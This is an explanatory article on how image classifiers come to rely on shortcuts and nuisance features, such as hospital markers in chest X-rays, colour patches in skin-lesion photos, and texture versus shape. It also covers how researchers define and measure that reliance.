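# Detecting shortcut and nuisance-feature reliance in image classifiers

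## What shortcuts and nuisance features are

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a classifier can score well for the wrong reason. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that seem to recognise cows well but fail on cows that are not on grass. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass was a good predictor of "cow". A cue like the grass is called a shortcut, and the usual way of checking a classifier does not reveal it.

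### Training and testing a classifier

An image passes through a series of layers in the network. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit uses adjustable weights to compute one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The vector of all activations at one layer represents the image at that stage. The last layer gives a probability for each class. VGG16, a standard network, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every place in the image. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For a two-class task, VGG16 outputs a pair of probabilities that add up to 1.

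Training sets the network's weights. They start out random or, more often, come from earlier training on many everyday photographs. The network then processes batches of labeled images. An algorithm measures how far the output probabilities are from the labels and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of the images to use, so the network can learn any property that reduces the error.

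Developers split their data into three parts to estimate how the network will do on new images, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) explain in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They use one part to set the weights and another to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They don't use the third, the held-out test set, until the network is finished. This catches memorisation, because a network that has merely stored its training images does badly on the held-out ones. But the split is usually random, so whatever occurs together in the training images also occurs together in the test images.

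Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. All three give the right answers on a held-out test set, so a score on that set can't be used to determine which rule a network learned. A shifted test set, which differs from the training data in some systematic way, can be used to do so. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other places, their network fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by location.

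Shape was the intended rule only because people expect it to be. The training images were equally consistent with the other two.

### Three terms to keep apart

A nuisance variable is a property of the image that should not affect the answer to the task. Whether a property is a nuisance variable depends only on the task, not on the dataset. Object size is a nuisance variable in any task about shape, but not when the task is to measure tumours.

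A spurious correlation occurs when a property correlates with the label in a dataset but plays no part in making the label correct. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) call a feature spurious if it is statistically informative about the label but has no causal relationship with it.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the classifier has to work. Object size is a shortcut in a shape task only when it correlates with the label. In the stars-and-moons dataset, size did correlate with the label because the moons were smaller, but the network classified the images by location. A dataset can therefore contain a shortcut that the trained network does not use, so we need a more careful definition of what it means for a network to "use" a cue.

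Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the conditions where the classifier has to work. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore appear in many X-rays with that diagnosis. The correlation probably holds in most hospitals, so a classifier that detects tubes could do well even on X-rays from a hospital that wasn't in its training data. It would still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet. Texture is also a difficult case, because networks trained on photographs tend to favour it over outline, but it is a real property of the object, as with an elephant's skin.

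An older name for shortcut reliance is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that drew crowds in early 20th-century Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. An official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to small changes in posture that his owner unknowingly made as the taps approached the right number. Every public performance had included this cue, much as a held-out test set includes the shortcut a classifier relies on.

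### Chest X-rays that give away the hospital

The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, partly because the harms are clear and the data come from a few identifiable places. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network at Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

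A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by which of the two hospitals they came from gets 0.861 on the held-out set.

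The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The high figure appeared only when the test set mixed the two hospitals, so that telling them apart raised the score. That figure overstated the network's performance from the start, so the fall to 0.815 does not mean the network got worse at a new site.

The X-rays contain enough information to identify the hospital they came from. A separate network trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Removing it would not have solved the problem, because on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

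A network can learn to identify the hospital when trained to do so, but this does not show that the pneumonia network relied on that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at about 5% while changing the share of cases from each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set has only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but a gap that wide is well outside the margin of error.

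Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Swapping the small left/right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

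Testing a classifier on X-rays from a new hospital can only expose shortcuts that work less well there. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If either correlates with the diagnosis at both hospitals, a classifier can rely on it and still pass the test.

### Coloured patches and surgical ink

Some photographs of skin lesions in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain an easily visible cue, a coloured patch for calibrating the camera. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

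They trained a VGG16 on these images and then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those where the patch covered the lesion. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, dropped from 0.886 to 0.191. To check that the patch caused this, rather than the loss of what it covered, they filled the same area with artificial skin instead, and the large drops went away. Painting skin over the patches in benign images had a smaller effect, lowering specificity, the share of benign lesions that the classifier clears, from 0.999 to 0.788.

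The shortcut may not explain the whole fall in sensitivity, though. Nauta and colleagues trained a second network on images from which they had removed every patch, so it could not learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when they inserted patches. They suggest that this happened because the patches were unlike anything in its training data. Some of the first network's fall may have the same cause, so the difference between the two falls (about 0.70 against 0.33) is probably a better guide to the shortcut's effect.

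*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) avoids the problem of artificial edits by using photographs of real ink on real skin. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without the violet marks that surgeons draw, and ran both versions through a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. With ink on the skin, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, meaning that the network classified more than half of the harmless moles as melanomas. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training data had ink marks more often. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

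### What work from 2025 adds

Newer networks still have this problem. Le and colleagues trained five networks, including two vision transformers, a design that has replaced convolutional networks in many uses. On ISIC images, with patches inserted into malignant test images, average accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.86. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue where a network does worst, ranged from 0.42 down to 0.12, and the two transformers had the lowest values.

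The same paper shows that the damage depends on how strong the correlation is. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds. When half of the training birds were on the "wrong" background, a network correctly classified 84% of waterbirds on land. This fell to 74% with a quarter on the wrong background, 46% with 5%, and 22% with none, so even a small share of exceptions in the training data made a large difference.

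One response to shortcuts is to clean the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (March 2025) attributes much of the failure to produce clinically usable models during the pandemic to shortcuts such as patient positioning and text annotations, and presents software that checks X-ray collections before they are used for training. This helps most with cues that people can name. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses cues that people cannot see. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably. If one sex has more Alzheimer's diagnoses in the training data, a network can use sex as a shortcut to predict the disease, and inspecting the scans by eye will not reveal it.

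### A toy task

Hospital data are poorly suited to studying how detection methods behave, because hospital, patient age, X-ray machine and severity of illness vary together. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than the NIH's, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Nobody can change one of these properties in an existing X-ray while keeping the others fixed.

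A variant of the stars and moons removes that difficulty. Each image shows one white figure on a black background. The figure is a star or a moon, small or large, and on the left or right, and the dataset contains equal numbers of all eight combinations. The label is the shape. Size and position are nuisance variables but not shortcuts, since exactly half of the large figures are stars and so are half of the figures on the left.

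Now suppose that 90% of the stars in the training set are large and 90% of the moons are small. A rule that uses only size is 90% accurate on both the training images and a held-out test set. Its accuracy falls to 50% on the balanced set and 10% on a set with the correlation reversed. A rule that uses only shape is 100% accurate on all of them. A real network's output may well depend partly on each cue.

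A network still carries information about size even if it trains on the balanced set. A large star covers different pixels from a small one, so the two produce different activations in the early layers, whether or not the difference affects the answer.

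## What it means for a classifier to use a cue

Saying that a classifier "uses" object size can mean that size predicts the label in the data, that the network's activations carry information about size, or that the network's output depends on size. The third claim implies the second, because changing the size can change the output only by changing the activations. None of the claims otherwise implies another.

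### Prediction, encoding and dependence

Counting examples in a dataset shows whether a cue predicts the label, but reveals little about whether a network uses that cue. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They generated images of a single bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so colour alone would have given 90% accuracy. They then flipped the colour of each test bar and kept everything else the same. With enough training data, the network classified the bars the same way in both colours. TCAV, an older method that scores the importance of human concepts from a network's activations, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think this was probably because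 colour and class were correlated.

A network encodes a cue if a decoder, a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen activations, can recover the cue from them. Whether a network meets this definition depends on which decoders are allowed. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) measure how much the best allowed decoder can lower its prediction error by using the activations instead of guessing without them. If only linear decoders are allowed, which work from a weighted sum of the activations, a network can carry plenty of information about a cue in a nonlinear form and still score close to zero.

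A layer can also carry part of a cue and lose the rest. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) describes a layer that keeps only the square of a number. If the number is a figure's horizontal position, measured from the centre, a decoder can recover how far the figure is from the centre, but none can recover which side it is on.

The same paper proves that a cue can be decodable and have no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two units, one for shape and one for size, and the output gives the size unit a weight of zero. A decoder can read the size with 100% accuracy, but changing the size can't alter the output. Multiplying the size unit's activations by a hundred would make size dominate the layer and still leave the output unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in human vision. Researchers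 can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

### Defining reliance

Reliance is the change in a classifier's output when someone changes the cue and holds the rest of the image fixed. For a cue C that is either present (1) or absent (0), Goyal and colleagues write it as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

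f(I) is the output for an image I, and E is an average over images. The "do" means the experimenter sets the cue, rather than picking images that already have it.

The definition assumes that a cue can change while the rest of the image stays the same, which isn't always possible. Enlarging a white star also increases the number of white pixels, so an experiment that changes the star's size can't show whether the network responds to size or pixel count. Goyal and colleagues point out that the assumption may also fail when two concepts exclude each other.

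### A worked example

In the earlier example of stars and moons, let the shape s be +1 for a star and −1 for a moon, and let the size z be +1 for a large figure and −1 for a small one. Half of the images show stars, and z equals s in 95% of the training images. A network computes a score and outputs "star" if the score is positive and "moon" if it is negative. The table compares two possible networks.

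| Figure | Share of training images | 2s + 3z | Answer | 3s + 2z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large star | 47.5% | +5 | star | +5 | star |
| Small star | 2.5% | −1 | moon | +1 | star |
| Large moon | 2.5% | +1 | star | −1 | moon |
| Small moon | 47.5% | −5 | moon | −5 | moon |

The answer from 2s + 3z matches the size in every row. Its accuracy is therefore 95% on held-out images from the same source, 50% when size is random, and 0% on images where shape and size conflict. A network that computed 3z, which doesn't depend on shape, would have the same three accuracies. The two networks differ only in their scores, because changing the shape changes 2s + 3z by 4 but leaves 3z the same.

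The classifier 3s + 2z gives the answer that matches the shape in every row, and its accuracy is 100% on all three test sets. Its score still depends on size. Shrinking a large star lowers the score from 5 to 1. When scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way, with the logistic function, the probability drops from 99% to 73%.

Researchers therefore have to say whether they are measuring a change in score or a change in decision. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measure how much the score of the originally predicted class drops when they remove the cue. Any drop counts as reliance, even if the predicted label stays the same. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024), which is about text classifiers, measures the share of predicted labels that change. When size changes, that share is 100% for 2s + 3z and 0% for 3s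 + 2z, while the scores move by 6 and 4.

A change in decision matters to someone who sees only the answers, but whether the decision changes depends on the threshold. Suppose a user of the network 3s + 2z wants fewer false alarms and requires a score above 2 before accepting "star". The network now misses every small star. It already relied on size before the threshold was raised, but a test of decisions alone at the old threshold would not have detected this.

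The example also shows why one has to change the cue rather than compare existing images. A network that computes 2s is unaffected by size. Yet its average score in the training data is 1.8 for large figures and −1.8 for small ones, because 95% of the large figures are stars. Shape accounts for the whole gap of 3.6. Changing each figure's size while keeping its shape fixed gives a difference of zero, which correctly reflects that size has no effect.

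### Hard cases

A classifier can rely entirely on two cues and still give the same output when either one is changed, if the other is enough on its own. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers networks that read handwritten digits in images where the ink is red exactly when the digit is 5 or higher. Such a network might respond to the digit, to the ink, to either one, or only to both together, and held-out accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities. If it responds to either one, changing the ink of a red 7 doesn't affect the output because the digit is still high, and changing the 7 to a red 2 doesn't affect it because the ink is still red. Changing both cues at once reveals the dependence, as does starting from a 2 in another colour and adding one cue at a time. If the network needs both cues, removing either one from a red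 7 changes the output, but adding only one to a 2 in another colour does not.

Finding no effect from changing one cue is weak evidence against reliance on it if another cue in the image carries the same information. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they silence part of a brain. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced a planning area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Artificial networks can behave similarly, with later components partly making up for one that a researcher has switched off.

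Averages can hide a cue that matters for only one class. If a task has ten equally common classes, and a cue raises the probability of one class by 0.5 on that class's images but has no effect on other images, its average effect is 0.05. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel completely. *CEBaB* (2022), also on text classifiers, defines both an average effect and an effect for a single input, and the single-input version avoids both problems. Nauta and colleagues also avoided them by reporting the effect of coloured patches separately for malignant and benign lesions.

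Comparing only two values of a cue can also mislead if the cue has more than two. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gives the analogy of a drug whose benefit disappears at an extremely high dose, so a trial comparing no dose with the highest dose finds no effect. Similarly, a classifier might respond to medium-sized figures but treat tiny and huge ones alike. Changing the size in small steps would show this.

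The definition covers cues that people can't see. Reliance on a patient's sex in a brain scan is well defined, but measuring it requires a version of the scan that differs only in the patient's sex, and a person can't check by eye whether an edited scan meets that condition. For cues that are hard to edit directly, Goyal and colleagues use a generative model, a network that produces images with a chosen value of a concept. They warn that such a model can learn the correlation it is supposed to break and, for example, add cars to its pictures of bicycles.

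A classifier's reliance on a leopard's spots is fairly easy to measure, because the spots are easy to see and fairly easy to paint out. Deciding whether that reliance is a fault is harder, and measuring it may not settle the question. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability* that which information is relevant depends on how one describes the task. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't matter to a rat whose task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food and the rat could climb out. Similarly, spots are good evidence for labelling ordinary wildlife photographs, but a classifier that must also recognise black leopards or reject a leopard-print sofa needs to rely on them less.

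### Why a network may prefer a less predictive cue

In the worked example, shape gives the right label every time and size only 95% of the time, yet training can still give size the larger weight. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by distinguishing a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A large figure differs from a small one in far more pixels than a star differs from a moon of similar size, so size is plausibly the more available cue.

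Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the "core" cue and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, which is the cue's predictivity. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over an input of 100 dimensions, and added the two results. A larger factor makes a cue take up more of the input without changing its predictivity.

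They tested the trained networks on a grid of 900 inputs in which the two cues varied independently. If we code decisions as +1 and −1, their measure of reliance is

|average of decision × sign of shortcut| − |average of decision × sign of core cue|

This measure of reliance is +1 when the classifier's decisions follow only the shortcut z and −1 when they follow only the core cue s. The score 2s + 3z gets +1 and 3s + 2z gets −1, because the measure depends only on decisions and misses smaller effects on the score. When neither cue is perfect, some reliance on the weaker one can be optimal. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier and called the remainder the shortcut bias.

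When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough relative to the core cue, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This bias also grew with the number of layers in tests where the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core cue.

The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and made the circle four times as large. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied on the circle more than the optimal classifier would, even when the circle was less predictive than the square. The researchers also trained networks on the Waterbirds images, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy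 on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. It rose again when they enlarged the birds, deleted patches of the background, or turned the background grey. These changes make the background less available without changing how well it predicts the label, so they are good evidence that availability affects a network's reliance on a cue separately from predictivity.

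Networks with only linear units receive the same input numbers but show little of the bias, so larger numbers alone don't explain it. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived how amplification and predictivity trade off. Let a be a cue's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplifications. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. This figure illustrates the trade-off but shouldn't be taken as a forecast for real networks, because the derivation uses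 an approximate formula for ReLU units and assumes that the examples in each class are tightly clustered.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such constructed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of cues and found it was higher for cues that correlated more strongly with the label. When there were several shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect one that the network learned later than another.

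### Should "representation" mean use?

In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish information that a system merely encodes, which it "represents" with a small r, from information that it uses, which it "Represents" with a capital R. They argue that researchers apply too weak a standard when, as they often do, they say that a layer "represents" size because a decoder can read size from it. For example, experimenters can decode from face-selective neurons whether someone is looking at a house or a chair, but if this activity contributes nothing to recognising houses and chairs, it doesn't Represent them. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) had already warned neuroscientists that calling information a representation implies that other regions read it out and that it affects behaviour, and that successful decoding shows neither.

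Prince and colleagues support their argument with a test on AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. They used one of its layers to predict the responses of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. They fitted the prediction with two methods: ridge regression, which could spread its weights over many units, and a method that favoured a few units and allowed only positive weights. Both predicted responses to new images about equally well. For each method, they then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and recorded how much AlexNet's accuracy fell on each of 1,000 object categories. The correlation between the two patterns of losses was only 0.149, so two methods that described what the layer encodes about equally well led to very different conclusions about what its units do. However, the test used only one volunteer and one layer. Some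 of the disagreement may also come from the 1% cut-off, which leaves out much of the total weight when the weights are spread widely.

Baker and colleagues reply, in effect, that studies of encoding and studies of use answer different questions. They distinguish information that is present, information in a format that some later process could use, and information that does affect behaviour. They don't rank one kind of study above another. A study restricted to current use would miss information that becomes important later. Their example is someone who memorises a foreign phrase by sound and only afterwards learns the language. Similarly, a network retrained for a new task can use information that had no effect on how it performed the old one. A network that encodes a patient's sex without relying on it could start relying on it if retrained on data where sex predicts the diagnosis.

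Measuring encoding can also help in choosing a repair. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates errors that arise because the earlier layers have lost the core cue from errors that arise because the final classifier underuses it. Retraining the last layer on balanced data may be enough to fix the second kind, but it can't fix the first because a new last layer can't recover a cue that the earlier layers have lost.

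If no decoder of any kind can recover a cue from a layer, and the output depends on the image only through that layer, then the output can't depend on the cue. A failed linear decoder doesn't establish this, because later layers are nonlinear and may be able to extract a cue that a linear decoder misses.

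## Texture or shape: tests with conflicting and suppressed cues

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and the texture of its fur. If a classifier labels the photograph "cat", the answer could depend on either cue or on both. Researchers separate the cues in two main ways. They build a cue-conflict image, in which the outline and texture come from different classes, and record which class the network outputs. Or they weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how far accuracy falls. Researchers have used both tests on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and drawn opposite conclusions.

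### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) designed the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* for convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks could still classify pictures with scrambled parts and did badly on line drawings, which cast doubt on the common view that they recognise objects by combining edges into larger and larger shapes. The line drawings were weak evidence, because the networks had been trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

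The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. The texture for an animal was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. For many manufactured objects, it was a picture of many of them together, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

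They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, in which an algorithm adjusts an image's pixels step by step. The adjustments bring the activations that the image produces in a trained network close to those for the object photograph, and the correlations between activations close to those for the texture picture. The correlations record which local patterns occur together but not where. The finished image therefore keeps the object's layout and takes on the texture picture's surface.

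Geirhos and colleagues used five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They excluded 80 from the analysis because the shape and texture categories were the same. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

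The test counts only two kinds of answer. For a cat's outline with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape decision and "elephant" is a texture decision. Any other answer drops out. The result is

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

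### Where the texture bias comes from

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that different training data can change the bias without a change to the network's design. They made a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the class. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

The network didn't need to learn much about shape to classify most of the ordinary photographs. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which can't relate distant parts of an object, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When the researchers trained and tested the same design on the painted versions, this fell to 10.0%.

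In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of texture bias, first testing whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape at all. One dataset used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from convolution.

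The usual practice of training on random crops contributes to texture bias. A crop can cover as little as 8% of the picture, which may show plenty of an animal's fur but little of its outline. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% when trained on random crops and 28.4% when trained on the centre of each picture.

Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted colours, blurred images and added noise, and each change raised the shape bias further. Together with larger crops and longer training, these changes brought the shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so texture had been helping the network classify them.

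Many researchers have since proposed training methods to reduce texture bias. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) used formal significance tests to compare a range of these methods and found that some had no significant effect. Training with some of them is also unstable, so a difference between two runs is poor evidence that a method works.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict images and to the conclusions people draw from them. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that pools evidence from the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture class. Participants in the original experiment clicked on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards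 shape. More fundamentally, Burgert and colleagues argue that a network's preference between two conflicting cues does not measure how much it depends on either one in ordinary photographs.

Their alternative is to suppress one cue and leave the others in place. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
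- To disrupt local shape, such as the contour of an ear, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives relative accuracy, accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. The two ResNet-50 networks share an architecture but were trained differently. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and the last four rows show vision transformers.

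| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
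| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy without texture but just over a quarter after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. They also suppressed two cues at once on standard photograph datasets. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

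### Whether preference under conflict measures reliance

The two results about texture are compatible. Suppose a network separates cats from elephants with the score 2s + 3t, the same kind of score as in the stars-and-moons example. Here s stands for shape and t for texture, and each is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. Differences between images add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

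An ordinary cat scores 5 on average, so the network is almost always right. Without texture, the average falls to 2 and the network is right 98% of the time. A cat's outline with elephant skin scores −1 on average, and the network answers "elephant" 84% of the time. The network thus has a shape bias of 16%, lower than ResNet-50's, but removing texture reduces its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

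Texture and shape agree in ordinary photographs, so the two cues have to be separated to test reliance on them. Suppression tests remove one cue and measure how well the network classifies images with the other. Conflict tests replace one cue with that of a different class and measure which cue has more influence on the output. Both involve changing a cue and observing the output, as the definition of reliance requires. Shape bias only compares the two cues, so it can't show whether a network relies heavily on both or weakly on both.

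The human results also show why suppression can't replace the conflict test. People nearly always went by shape in the conflict test, but they kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, compared with 83.2% for ResNet-50 with basic training. People probably kept more of their accuracy because they can recognise a cat from a single large piece showing its head, but treating the shuffle test as a direct measure of reliance would imply that they rely on global shape less than the network does.

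However, the example doesn't explain ResNet-50's loss of 72% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. In the example, removing shape would cause an even smaller loss than removing texture. Either the network depends on local shape more than the conflict test suggests, or shuffling does more than remove shape.

### Whether discarded answers matter

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the image's shape nor its texture. Hermann and colleagues report that ResNet-50 gave the shape class for 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture class for 48.4%, so its shape bias of 19.5% is calculated from only about 60% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

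Shape bias counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, so a network can score higher just by giving fewer texture answers. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to detect whether a picture had been rotated, and retrained only its final part to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for an equivalent network trained on object labels throughout. The rotation-trained network was worse at recognising texture but not noticeably better at recognising shape. It gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%) and about the same share of shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%), and over half of its answers matched neither cue.

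The changes to training images that raised shape bias to 62.2% increased shape answers from 11.7% to 38.3% and reduced texture answers from 48.4% to 23.3%. This is much better evidence of a shift towards shape than the rotation result, but the ratio alone doesn't show the difference.

The choice of pictures creates another imbalance. Geirhos and colleagues checked that the networks could recognise each texture picture and each object photograph. The texture pictures contained little besides texture, but the photographs contained both texture and shape. The networks did much worse than people at recognising the objects as black silhouettes. They may therefore have made some texture decisions because they couldn't recognise the shape.

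### Whether each test changes only the intended cue

One of the original control experiments gives some support to the complaint about backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. But these images also lacked the contours inside the object, so the comparison doesn't isolate the background's effect. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words but didn't repeat the conflict test using the words, so how much the icons influenced people remains unknown.

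Suppression tests can remove more of one cue than of the other. Burgert and colleagues measured what each method removed, using fine-scale contrast as a proxy for texture and edge agreement as a proxy for shape. The original image scores 1.0 on both measures. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left texture at 1.0 and shape at 0.18. The test therefore removed about half of the texture when suppressing texture, but more than four fifths of the shape when suppressing shape.

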